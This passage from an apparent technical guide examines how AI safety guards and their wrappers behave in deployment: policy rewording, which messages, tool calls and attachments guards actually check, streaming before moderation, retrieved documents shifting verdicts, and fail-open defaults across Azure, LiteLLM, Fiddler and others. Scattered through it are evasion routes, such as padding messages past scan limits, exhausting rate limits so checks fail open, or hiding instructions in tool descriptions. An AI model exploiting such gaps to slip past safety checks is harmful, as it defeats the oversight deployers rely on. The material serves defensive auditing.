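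The same study shows why a wrapper shouldn't shorten a policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave general models either 242 words of category descriptions or longer versions, up to about 3,000 words, that added Bluesky's reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. These rules came from Hive, a moderation company whose software Bluesky uses, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow.

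If the pharmacy's wrapper accepts only a category name and a one-line description, the pharmacy should expect more false blocks than its full policy would produce. The short description is most likely to leave out exceptions, such as permission to discuss overdose symptoms with a worried parent.

### Rewording a policy

A guard should give the same verdict under two policies that differ only in wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests this on general language models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". These judges do the same job as a guard with a supplied policy, though they were not trained specifically as guards.

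The researchers had another model rewrite the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people checked samples of the rewrites for changes in meaning, including changes in what the policy covered and how much risk it allowed. Some verdicts change even when a judge receives exactly the same prompt twice, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that rate:

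$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}=P_{\text{flip}}-P_{\text{jitter}}$$

Here $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that changed when the prompt stayed the same. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". The last column below gives the share of verdicts that changed after this replacement, without subtracting $P_{\text{jitter}}$.

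| Judge | Same prompt again | Exceptions moved, extra changes | All equivalent rewrites, extra changes | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In tests by Weng and colleagues, making the policy more lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts, and all but one of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed at most about 10% of verdicts beyond the usual noise, and none beyond it for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test. These figures don't support the paper's claim that judges react to real changes in meaning and to mere rewording "with comparable strength".

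The larger effect matters more to anyone reading a verdict. If up to 71% of verdicts on these cases can depend on whether the policy is strict or lenient, readers can learn little about how the agent behaved from a log of verdicts that omits the policy. The cases overstate the effect for ordinary traffic because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many on which human annotators' strict and lenient labels differed.

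The smaller effect still matters when somebody tidies up a policy file. A change of a few percentage points is enough to alter which messages a pharmacy blocks, and the person who moved the exceptions to the front had no reason to expect it. Adding irrelevant details such as version tags and audit dates to the policy changed 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, compared with 6.8% when the policy stayed the same. Storing such details separately from the text that the guard reads is safer.

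### Policy snapshots at Uber

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber manages written policies for its customer-facing agents. Each agent has lists of allowed and blocked intents, both for users' requests and for the agent's replies. A general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the relevant lists and decides whether to allow or block a message. To change a policy, a team goes through these steps:

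1. The team copies the current policy and edits the copy, leaving the active version alone.
2. It tests the new version on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on samples of live traffic. It keeps the examples that prompted the change out of this test.
3. If the results meet limits set in advance for security, false blocks, reliability and speed, a person who didn't make the change reviews it.
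4. The new version runs in "shadow mode", in which it judges live traffic without affecting users, and the team examines its disagreements with the active policy.
5. The new version starts blocking messages for a limited share of traffic, and then becomes the active policy. If it performs badly, the old one stays in force or returns.

The system enforces a fixed copy of the lists, called a deployment snapshot, and uses the same snapshot from shadow mode onwards. Later edits to the working lists don't change the snapshot. Because the system also records the policy version for each decision, an investigator can see which rules applied to an old verdict.

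Uber's tests also show how much a policy's text can matter when the model stays the same. On 2,000 labelled messages, the model approved 25.0% of those it should have blocked when it had only a general description of the agent. Adding a list of allowed intents cut this to 9.9%, and revising the wording once cut it to 4.7%. False blocks stayed below 4% throughout. Pal and colleagues labelled the messages using the same list they gave the model, and revised the wording after studying the model's mistakes, so the gain on new messages may be smaller.

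A list of forbidden intents, used alone, caught only 14.5% of harmless requests that were outside an agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight, because nobody can list every irrelevant request. A deployer who can supply only forbidden categories would have the same problem.

Snapshots solve the problem of rules changing after a verdict, but they don't identify the rule a message broke. Uber's guard outputs a single token, allow or block, to keep its response time low. Li and colleagues' guard also gives a short output, but includes the policy that was broken. It reasons without writing the reasoning out and returns text such as "unsafe, policy 3", which a program can read easily.

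### Shared taxonomies

If every guard used the same categories, deployers could compare verdicts without building their own mappings. The best-known attempt at a shared set is the hazard taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry and academic group that develops AI benchmarks. Llama Guard 3's categories follow it closely. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues that verdicts from a home-made taxonomy are hard to cite or compare across systems, and maps its own guard's seven categories to MLCommons codes. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that adoption is still incomplete and that several organisations keep definitions that differ from the standard.

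Categories mapped to the same standard code can still differ in scope. The seven-category guard's "harmful advice" is broader than S6, the MLCommons code for specialised advice. The guard's self-harm category maps to S11, but the category description mentions only suicide and self-injury. Llama Guard 3 Vision's S11 also includes disordered eating, so it could label a message that encourages extreme dieting as S11 while the seven-category guard labels it safe.

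A standard category can also be wrong for the deployer. S6 covers medical advice, which the pharmacy's chatbot is meant to give. The pharmacy could switch S6 off, but the guard would then stop checking for dangerous medical advice too. The pharmacy's rule about doses for babies has no code of its own. Thirteen or so hazard categories can't cover everything in a detailed policy. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, counted 26,298 words in Meta's content rules for its social platforms.

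More detailed categories make this easier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a deployer can map fine-grained labels onto its own rules. If a guard separates advice about adults' doses from advice about babies' doses, the pharmacy can allow the first and block the second, and still report both as S6 to an outside auditor. The pharmacy can't work out from S6 alone which kind of advice a message contained. Merging categories is a garbling in Blackwell's sense, as is applying a threshold to a score.

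A shared code therefore works best as an addition to the deployer's own rule. The pharmacy's record could name the rule about babies' doses, give its exact text and list S6 as the nearest standard category, with a note that the match is partial. For a rule against recommending a competitor's shop, the record should leave the standard category empty.

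## What the guard was shown and what it never checked

A log can record the exact rule a guard applied and still be misleading, because the guard may never have received the text that broke the rule. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a rule that forbids doses for children under two. A parent tells it that their son is 14 months old, then that he has a fever, and then asks "How many millilitres should I give him?" The guard can apply the rule if it receives all three messages. If it receives only the last one, which doesn't include the child's age, "safe" is a reasonable verdict, and the application gets the same "allowed" as for a question about a ten-year-old.

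### Which messages reach the guard

Azure's content filter has for some time checked the latest user content for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's instructions for its classic Foundry portal describe the filter this way, in the same wording as in 2024. Microsoft's overview of Foundry guardrails describes the input check only as covering the prompt sent to a model or agent, so it is unclear how much of the conversation is checked.

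Under the classic instructions, a developer can tag retrieved documents, such as web pages or emails. The filter can then check them for hidden instructions to the model and check whether the reply agrees with the documents. The options for tagged documents don't include the four harm categories. If the developer puts a retrieved forum post describing methods of self-harm in the system message, the input check may therefore miss it, though the output check could still catch a reply that repeats it.

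Developers can have good reasons to let a guard check only part of a conversation. When LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, uses Amazon's Bedrock guardrails, it sends them the whole message history by default. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes an experimental setting that sends only the latest message, which is faster and cheaper and avoids unintended blocks caused by older system messages.

Another setting skips only text that has already passed. LiteLLM stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each piece that passes, and on later turns it sends Bedrock only text whose hash is new. In the fever example, Bedrock would check every message, but never the child's age and the question about the dose together. LiteLLM recommends the full scan for policies that depend on earlier context. It stores the hashes under a key made from the guardrail's name and the session, and keeps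 them for 24 hours by default. The key doesn't seem to include the policy, so if the pharmacy adds a rule at noon, Bedrock may never check text that passed in the morning against the new rule.

A check can also run without the material it needs. Bedrock's contextual grounding check can compare a reply with reference text and block claims that the text doesn't support. By default, LiteLLM sends Bedrock only the reply, so a grounding policy "never blocks anything", according to LiteLLM's documentation. A pharmacy that switched this policy on could easily mistake a month without violations for evidence that the reference text supported its replies.

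The same guard may receive different amounts of context on different requests. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes how LiteLLM checks replies with Cygnal, a guard from the security company Gray Swan. LiteLLM sends Cygnal the conversation, the reply with any tool calls, and the definitions of the available tools. But a deployer can leave out system or tool messages, and if LiteLLM can't read the conversation for some endpoint, it sends only the reply. A score of 0.2 may therefore be based on the reply and its conversation or on the reply alone.

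### Tool calls

When an AI agent acts through tools, the harmful part of an exchange may never appear in a chat message. If the pharmacy's agent orders 200 boxes of sleeping tablets for one customer, the order is a few fields of structured data. The wrapper has to convert those fields into a form the guard can read or leave them out.

OpenAI can return moderation scores along with a generated reply. These scores cover the arguments of tool calls and the tools' outputs when they appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names, descriptions or argument schemas. The main model reads the descriptions, so an attacker who controls a tool can put instructions there. Even if OpenAI scanned the descriptions, it might miss the attack, because none of its 13 moderation categories is meant for hidden instructions. A deployer may see that the input wasn't flagged and wrongly assume that the whole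 request was checked.

Bedrock's guardrail API has no content type for tool calls or tool definitions, so by default LiteLLM sends it only message text and tool results. LiteLLM 1.112.0 added two settings that convert the missing parts to plain text, one for the names and arguments of tool calls and one for tool descriptions. LiteLLM decodes the arguments first, so escaped characters can't hide a word from the guard. It also refuses to load a configuration that combines either setting with a mode in which the check would never run.

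On Foundry, a guardrail can scan the user's input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents built in Foundry's own agent service. In Microsoft's example, a model's guardrail checks inputs and outputs for violence, but an agent that uses the model has its own guardrail, which completely replaces the model's. If the agent's guardrail has no violence control for tools, Foundry doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses for violence, however strict the model's settings are.

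A guardrail can also include a control that has no effect. Foundry's groundedness check doesn't yet support agents, so a guardrail that includes it will apply the check to models but not to agents. An auditor who finds the check in a settings file therefore can't conclude that it ran.

Whether a message is checked may depend on how it is sent. MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that applies Azure's checks to messages between agents. The policy supports three transport protocols but moderates messages on only two of them, letting gRPC messages through unchecked.

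### Zeros and skipped files

OpenAI's moderation model accepts images, but seven of its 13 categories work only on text: the two harassment categories, the two hate categories, the two for illicit acts, and sexual content involving minors. According to OpenAI's guide, these categories return a score of 0 if an application sends an image without text. A photograph of a racist slogan, which the model doesn't check for hate, would therefore get nearly the same hate score as a harmless text message that it did check.

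The `category_applied_input_types` field in the response separates the two cases. For each category, it lists whether the score applies to text, an image or both, and an empty list means neither. Developers should check this field rather than look for exact zeros, because an unchecked category can have a nonzero score. In OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film, harassment scores 0.0012 and threatening harassment scores 0.0022, though both have empty lists. Self-harm, which the model did check in the image, scores 0.0011. A wrapper that keeps the scores but drops the lists makes all three look like ordinary low scores.

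Files can also go unchecked. Through LiteLLM, Bedrock can scan PNG and JPEG images up to a certain size, and documents whose source is text. It can't scan PDFs, audio, video or images sent by URL. By default, LiteLLM rejects a request that contains one of these and names the type of attachment in the error message. A deployer whose customers keep sending PDFs may set `skip_unscannable_attachments` to true to avoid these rejections. LiteLLM then lets the file through and checks only its title, so a PDF called "Patient leaflet" can pass without its contents being scanned.

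Defaults matter because few people look for a missing check. In the software library LangChain, a component that uses Azure to screen images checks only those in the latest message. By default, it screens the user's images but not the model's, so developers have to turn on screening for generated images.

### Text that users see before the check

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them, so the guard has to check unfinished text. Azure's default mode holds the text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, releases it if it passes, and repeats this until the reply ends. Users receive the reply in chunks that have already gone through the filter.

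Azure's asynchronous mode releases each token immediately and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees the filter's signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 170 English words, and a dangerous dose can be stated in ten. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described this mode as a preview for approved customers. Microsoft's later guide, *Content streaming*, lists it as generally available to all customers and suggests it for uses such as internal development tools. The guide recommends the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the pharmacy's.

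In asynchronous mode, the filter's results arrive as separate messages without any text. Each result gives three positions, counted in characters from the start of the prompt. `start_offset` and `end_offset` mark the stretch of text that the result applies to. `check_offset` marks how far moderation is complete, and it never decreases. If an application has displayed text up to position $L$, the amount still waiting for a complete check is

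$$L-\texttt{check\_offset}$$

Microsoft publishes two sample streams, one for a harmless question and one for a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude".

| Result message | `check_offset` | `start_offset` | `end_offset` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is color?", first | 44 | 44 | 198 | Safe |
| "What is color?", last | 506 | 44 | 571 | Safe |
| "Hey Jude", first | 65 | 65 | 1,056 | Safe in the four harm categories |
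| "Hey Jude", last | 65 | 65 | 1,056 | Copyrighted text; stream stopped |

In the second stream, the user could see 991 characters of the reply before it stopped. The first result for those characters was "safe" in all four harm categories, but an application that took this as clearance would have been wrong, because the copyright check didn't come back until a moment later. `check_offset` was still at 65, which showed that moderation of the reply wasn't complete.

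The last result in the first stream arrives after the message that marks the end of the reply, so an application that stops reading there will miss it. The final `check_offset` is 506 and the final `end_offset` is 571, so by Microsoft's definition the last 65 characters have a result but not a complete check. The question is 14 characters long, yet the first result starts at 44, presumably because the service counts some text that it wraps around the question. An application has to allow for that difference to remove the right words from the screen.

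AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in Bedrock's optional asynchronous mode, users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes, and that this mode can't mask sensitive information. OpenAI returns moderation scores for a streamed reply only when the reply is complete, so an application that displays the stream has already shown all of it.

By default, LiteLLM holds back the whole reply until it passes a single scan. A deployer who finds this too slow can scan the text as it streams. These scans run after every fifth chunk by default, and each covers all the text so far. A reply of 100 chunks is therefore scanned 20 times, at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 chunks, for a total of 1,050 chunks. Bedrock charges by the amount of text, so the deployer pays for more than ten times the length of the reply. Scanning once at the end is cheaper, but the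 user has already read the reply by then, and LiteLLM calls this option "detect-and-log, not prevention". A log entry of "blocked" can therefore mean that the user saw nothing, a few sentences or nearly everything, unless the log also records how much text was sent before the verdict.

### One safety case in several formats

Even a guard that receives everything may not handle the format it arrives in. In October 2026, *UniGuard* tested how well guards trained on one kind of input perform on others. A guard should recognise an attempt to leak private data whether it appears as a user's request, a tool call deep in an agent's log, or a message between agents.

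The researchers took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets. They kept the original prompts and, where available, the replies. A language model then turned each case into a conversation, logs of a single agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. The prompts averaged 53 tokens and the single-agent logs about 1,000. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard with 600 million parameters, on the resulting 8,482 examples.

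The training rewarded correct verdicts and pushed the guard to represent different versions of the same case similarly. It also penalised confidence that didn't carry over from one version to another. If $c$ is the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, and $r$ is the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions with the same label, the penalty is

$$0.2\,\max(0,\;c-r-0.05)^2+0.1\,\max(0,\;r-c-0.05)^2$$

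Suppose the guard is 95% confident about a prompt but gives the correct label only 60% confidence on the agent log of the same case. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018. The penalty for underconfidence of the same size is half as large, because a person can still review a case the guard is unsure about.

The tests used three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training. ATBench contains long logs of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with user-written rules. The table gives each benchmark's F1, then its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy), both in points.

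| Guard | F1, ATBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench | ECE, ATBench | ECE, PolicyGuardBench | ECE, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 | 38.85 | 32.30 | 41.27 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), the base model | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 | 49.20 | 41.35 | 39.50 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 8.28 | 8.02 | 70.41 | 34.98 | 37.55 | 15.41 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 | 33.62 | 46.30 | 44.72 |
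| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 | 44.98 | 15.24 | 8.17 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 | 22.03 | 45.72 | 19.42 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 | 7.93 | 9.95 | 5.94 |

Every public guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one benchmark. PolicyGuard was well calibrated on DynaBench, with an error of 8.17, but its error on ATBench was 44.98. UniGuard's F1 averaged 45.12 points higher than its base model's, and its calibration error was 35.41 points lower. On ordinary prompts and replies, its F1 hardly changed. GPT-5.2 had a higher F1 than UniGuard on all three benchmarks, but the paper gives no calibration error for it or for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their APIs didn't return the probabilities needed to calculate it.

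When the researchers left out the confidence penalty, F1 stayed about the same but the calibration error rose to between 25 and 38 points. Temperature scaling reduced it only to between 12 and 22. The difference matters to a deployer that lets the guard decide confident cases and sends the rest to a person. The researchers chose a confidence cutoff on their own development data so the guard would decide at least 80% of cases. On ATBench, the version without the penalty decided only 34%, so reviewers would have received 66% of cases instead of the planned maximum of 20%. The full version decided 73%. Its F1 on the cases it decided was lower, at 74.95 against 87.54, partly because it had accepted harder ones.

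These numbers don't isolate the effect of format. None of the three benchmarks shows the same case in several formats, and two use policies unfamiliar to the guards, so a low score can mean that a guard misread the log or that its built-in rules don't cover the violation. The guards' internal representations provide more direct evidence. In the base model, an example's nearest neighbor was another version of the same case only 3% of the time, compared with 43% after training. That test used the researchers' own synthetic examples, and real agent logs are probably messier.

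### How retrieved documents change a verdict

Giving a guard more text can also make it perform worse. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before the main model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A wrapper can send the guard the question alone or the whole assembled prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this choice changes the verdict.

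The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia for each. Five guards judged every question with and without the passages. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, general models that the researchers prompted to act as guards. For the output check, eight language models wrote 54,179 replies. The guards judged each reply twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages.

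The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on questions, from about 3% for the steadiest guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. All the questions were harmful, so the 72% of changes that went from "unsafe" to "safe" were new mistakes. On replies, an average of 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% had replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

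A single harmless passage caused much of the effect. gpt-oss-20B changed 12.4% of its verdicts on replies with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For the other guards, extra passages added only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on replies. On questions, more passages could make the changes more harmful. New mistakes made up 55% of Llama Guard 4's changes with one passage and 95% with ten. Passages picked at random also changed verdicts, so the passages didn't have to be about the question.

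She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were mistakes. Encyclopedia text seems to push guards towards "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless questions but less accurate on harmful ones. Adding documents therefore moves the operating point, much as raising a threshold would, even though the deployer has changed no setting.

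Telling the five guards to ignore the documents made verdicts on replies steadier for all of them. On questions, it did so for only three, and for four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes. Having gpt-oss-120B reason more reduced the changes by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies.

The pharmacy could avoid some of this by checking the customer's messages in one call and the retrieved documents in another. The first call should include the earlier messages, or the guard will miss the 14-month-old again. Two calls cost more, and they can still miss a reply that is dangerous only when combined with a document. With either arrangement, the pharmacy can reproduce a verdict later only if the log holds the exact text the guard received, or at least a list of the messages, files and documents that went into it.

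## Errors and timeouts that count as approval

The pharmacy's gateway log can list every message sent to the guard even if the guard classified none of them. The connection may have broken, the guard may have taken too long, or it may have returned text that the wrapper couldn't parse. Because a customer is waiting, some layer of the software has to respond without a verdict, and the application often receives that response as an ordinary "allowed".

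### Four states and two values

When the guard gives no usable answer, a wrapper can fail open and let the content through, or fail closed and block it. A check can end in four ways other than a clear violation.

| What happened | Example | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and allowed | The guard scores a question about opening hours at 0.001 | Allow | Allow |
| Checked and uncertain | The guard scores a message at 0.45, or asks for a person's approval | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold |
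| Not checked | The guard's server is down or too slow | Allow | Block |
| Checked, with an unreadable answer | The guard returns empty text | Allow | Block |

A boolean can't distinguish a guard failure from a real verdict. Suppose the guard is down for an hour, and 125 of the 1,000 messages that arrive are harmful. A dashboard that counts blocked messages as violations will show none for that hour if the wrapper fails open, and 1,000 if it fails closed.

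An uncertain verdict can be lost even when the guard has a label for it. The security vendor NeuralTrust has an "ask" verdict for cases that need someone's approval. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a guide to connecting its guard to the LiteLLM gateway, explains that the connection has no way to request that approval, so it forwards the message and logs the verdict. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a standard for checking what AI agents do, has "warn" and "escalate" as well as "allow" and "deny", so an application can receive an uncertain result as something other than a pass.

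### When to fail open and when to fail closed

The argument for failing open is that it keeps the chatbot available when the guard breaks. For example, a parent who needs to know what to do about a swallowed tablet is worse off with an error message than with an unchecked answer that is probably fine.

The argument for failing closed is that deployers add a guard because some messages are dangerous, and those messages are just as dangerous when the guard is down. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, which describes how any vendor can connect a guard to the gateway, says the default is to block because a guard is usually a security control. It advises deployers to let unchecked requests through only if availability matters more to them than security.

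A deployer can decide whether to fail open or closed by weighing how bad each kind of mistake is. Without a score, the best estimate of the probability that a message is harmful is the share of harmful messages among those the guard failed to check, and the deployer can compare that share with its usual threshold. The pharmacy, which treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false block, should fail closed if the share is above 10%. Deployer A, which treats both mistakes as equally bad, should do so only if the share is above 50%. For 1,000 unchecked messages, the losses are as follows.

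| Deployer | Harmful share | Loss if it fails open | Loss if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 12.5% | 1,125 | 875 |
| Pharmacy | 2% | 180 | 980 |
| Deployer A | 12.5% | 125 | 875 |

Unchecked messages may be harmful more often than ordinary traffic, because a sender can sometimes cause the failure. For example, someone who learns that very long messages go unchecked can pad a harmful message to avoid the check. If 2% of the pharmacy's messages are normally harmful, failing open is right for random outages but wrong for failures that attackers can trigger.

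Failing closed also makes a broken guard easier to notice, because customers complain when a chatbot refuses every question. A guard that fails open can stay broken for weeks because nobody complains about a skipped check.

Deployers can also make a guard fault-tolerant. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider to distinguish fault tolerance from fail-safe behaviour. A fail-safe system stops a hazardous operation when it can no longer guarantee protection, while a fault-tolerant one keeps the protection working after a part has failed, for example by having a spare. For a guard, fault tolerance could mean a second guard or another attempt. LiteLLM can resend a check up to five times if it times out or loses its connection. Each attempt gets the full time limit, so with a limit of five seconds and one retry, a customer may wait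 ten seconds. Retries help with brief faults but not with a guard that is down for hours.

The pharmacy could also send unchecked messages to its pharmacist, if the pharmacist had time to read them. At 0.5 per message, the 1,000 messages in the table's first row would cost 500, less than either failing open or failing closed.

A system that fails closed can still allow a few actions known to be safe. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a defence for robots controlled by language models. If the defence can't verify an order, because a signature is invalid or the policy checker crashes, the robot doesn't carry it out. A separate, narrow policy can approve emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or asking a person for help. The pharmacy's equivalent would be a fixed message with phone numbers for a helpline and the shop, which needs no guard because no model writes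 it.

### Azure's unfiltered replies

In 2024, Microsoft documented that if Azure's content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response has HTTP status 200, the usual code for success. *Content filtering overview*, a later version of the page, describes the same behaviour.

The only sign that a reply went unfiltered is an error object inside the filter's results, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". The `finish_reason` field, which gives the reason the reply ended, doesn't identify unfiltered replies. In Microsoft's sample of one, the value is "length", which can also appear on a reply that passed the filter.

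In a genuine pass, as shown in Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, each of the four harm categories has a severity of "safe" and a `filtered` value of false. The error object has no categories. But a typical program would block the reply only if it found a category with `filtered` set to true. It would find none in an error object, so it would show the reply.

A program can't treat a missing result as a failed check either, because according to the overview, the response has no moderation details when every reply passes. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object instead. A deployer who wants to fail closed can then discard any reply that has one.

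Even this test depends on a field name. Microsoft's 2024 documentation put ordinary results in `content_filter_results` and the error in `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". The later page uses the plural for both. The API may have changed, or Microsoft may have corrected a typo. A program that checks both names will work in either case.

### How an outage becomes "allow"

In NeuralTrust's published code for its LiteLLM connection, if the guard doesn't answer, LiteLLM by default returns a 503 error, and for an input check it never calls the main model. If the deployer sets `fail_open` to true, the code instead treats the outage as an approval. It returns the status "allow" and an empty list of findings, the same result that a harmless message produces.

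The code writes two log entries in that case. The first is a warning that the guard was unreachable and did not inspect the traffic. The second is the ordinary entry for a completed check, with the status "allow", no findings and no trace identifier. Anyone who filters out warnings or counts only completed checks sees a normal pass, apart from the missing identifier.

"Unreachable" covers outages and every response other than status 200, including 401, which usually means the access key is wrong, and 429, which means too many requests. If the pharmacy's key expires on Friday evening, every message over the weekend can pass unchecked. Rate limits are a worse problem, because someone could send enough messages to reach the limit and then send harmful ones unchecked.

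The same code can also let a message through when `fail_open` is off. It blocks only if the guard's status is exactly "block", so the message would go ahead if the guard returned HTTP 200 with no verdict or with a new verdict that the code has no case for.

Mend's *Error handling* describes a library that also continues by default when a guard fails to run, but reports the failure in the result. The result has `execution_failed` set to true and `enforcement_triggered` set to false, usually with the original error attached. An application can tell a failed check from a pass only by reading `execution_failed`, because `enforcement_triggered` is false in both cases.

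Mend's examples of failures include a missing software component and an invalid model name, both of which persist until someone fixes them. If a developer mistypes the model's name, every check will fail and let the message through. A stricter setting, `raise_guardrail_errors`, raises the error so that the application can block the message.

Mend calls its default setting "fail-safe" and its strict setting "fail-secure". The default lets the request continue when protection fails, but an engineer who uses "fail-safe" in the sense used for particle accelerators may expect the system to stop. Deployers can avoid this confusion by checking what a setting does instead of relying on its name.

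### A strict gateway and a lenient guard

LiteLLM's generic interface gives a guard three possible answers. `BLOCKED` stops the request, `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` lets a rewritten version through, and `NONE` lets the original through. The interface has no answer for a check that could not be completed, so a guard that fails has to return one of these three or an error.

LiteLLM has two settings for guard errors, and both block the request by default. `unreachable_fallback` covers a guard that LiteLLM can't reach, including timeouts and certain gateway errors. `fail_on_error` covers any failure, such as a malformed answer. If either setting allows the failure, the request proceeds. When `fail_on_error` is false, LiteLLM also logs each bypass at its "critical" level, with identifiers that an auditor can use to find the request.

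These settings apply only if LiteLLM knows that something has failed. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* explains how Fiddler's guard, which looks for personal data and secrets such as passwords, works with this interface. Fiddler has its own setting, `failure_mode`, for failures inside its service. If the deployer leaves it out, it is "open". A check can then fail like this:

1. LiteLLM sends a customer's message to Fiddler.
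2. One of Fiddler's detection models hangs, and the check runs out of time. The default limit is 12 seconds.
3. Fiddler returns status 200 and the answer `NONE`.
4. LiteLLM receives a valid answer and sends the message to the main model.

LiteLLM doesn't retry the check, block the message or write a critical log entry, because it treats the check as successful. An earlier version of Fiddler's page defines `NONE` as "No issues detected", but also lists it as the answer when a detector times out in open mode and the request proceeds unscanned. According to that version, Fiddler logs the failed check in its own system, but this information doesn't reach the gateway.

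The result can depend on whether LiteLLM or Fiddler times out first. If the pharmacy has set LiteLLM to wait only five seconds, LiteLLM times out before Fiddler does, treats the guard as unreachable and blocks the message. If LiteLLM waits for 15 seconds, Fiddler's `NONE` arrives before LiteLLM times out, and the message passes. Lengthening LiteLLM's limit to reduce errors could therefore let through unchecked messages that would otherwise have been blocked.

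With the default settings, the outcome varies with the type of failure.

| What goes wrong | Setting that decides | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler | `unreachable_fallback` and `fail_on_error` | Block |
| Fiddler returns a malformed answer | `fail_on_error` | Block |
| A Fiddler detector times out or returns an error | `failure_mode` | Allow |
| Ordinary text exceeds the scanning limit | `failure_mode` | Allow the unscanned part |
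| A tool call's arguments exceed the scanning limit | None | Block |

Fiddler scans up to 50,000 characters per request by default. It starts with the newest content and skips any piece that doesn't fit instead of truncating it. A single message of 60,000 characters would presumably go unscanned in open mode. Senders control the length of their messages, so an attacker could cause this failure.

Fiddler says it keeps the fail-open default for backward compatibility. This is a real concern, because changing the default would make some customers' applications start refusing requests whenever a detector was slow. Fiddler's sample configuration sets all three controls to block, which protects anyone who copies it. The risk is to deployers who leave out `failure_mode` and assume the whole system fails closed because LiteLLM does.

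Other guards connected to LiteLLM have different settings. The defaults below come from LiteLLM's pages on Vigil Guard, PANW Prisma AIRS, XecGuard and Gray Swan's Cygnal.

| Guard | Setting | Default when the guard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil Guard | `unreachable_fallback` | Block |
| Prisma AIRS | `fallback_on_error` | Block |
| XecGuard | `block_on_error` | Block |
| Cygnal | `fail_open` | Allow |

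If a deployer moves from Vigil Guard to Cygnal and keeps the defaults, the guard fails open instead of closed. Names are unreliable here too, since `unreachable_fallback` covers malformed answers for Vigil Guard but not on the generic interface. Prisma AIRS always blocks on configuration errors, even if the deployer has chosen to allow requests during an outage, so a mistyped setting can't switch the guard off unnoticed.

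Logs can distinguish guard failures from approvals even when the interface doesn't. According to LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails*, the log entry for that guard has a status of `success`, `guardrail_intervened` or `guardrail_failed_to_respond`. An auditor can count entries with the third status to find out how often the guard failed to respond. That count would miss any failure returned as an ordinary answer, because it would be logged as a success.

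### Answers that a parser can't read

A guard can also run to the end and return something other than a verdict. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library handles this differently for different guards.

According to the *WildGuard* page, the library fails closed, setting `valid` to false and adding a `parse_failure` mark to the result, if it can't find the verdict on the user's request, or the verdict on the reply when it asked for one. The *gpt-oss-safeguard* page describes the same behavior when the text contains neither "VIOLATION" nor "SAFE" in a form the library can read.

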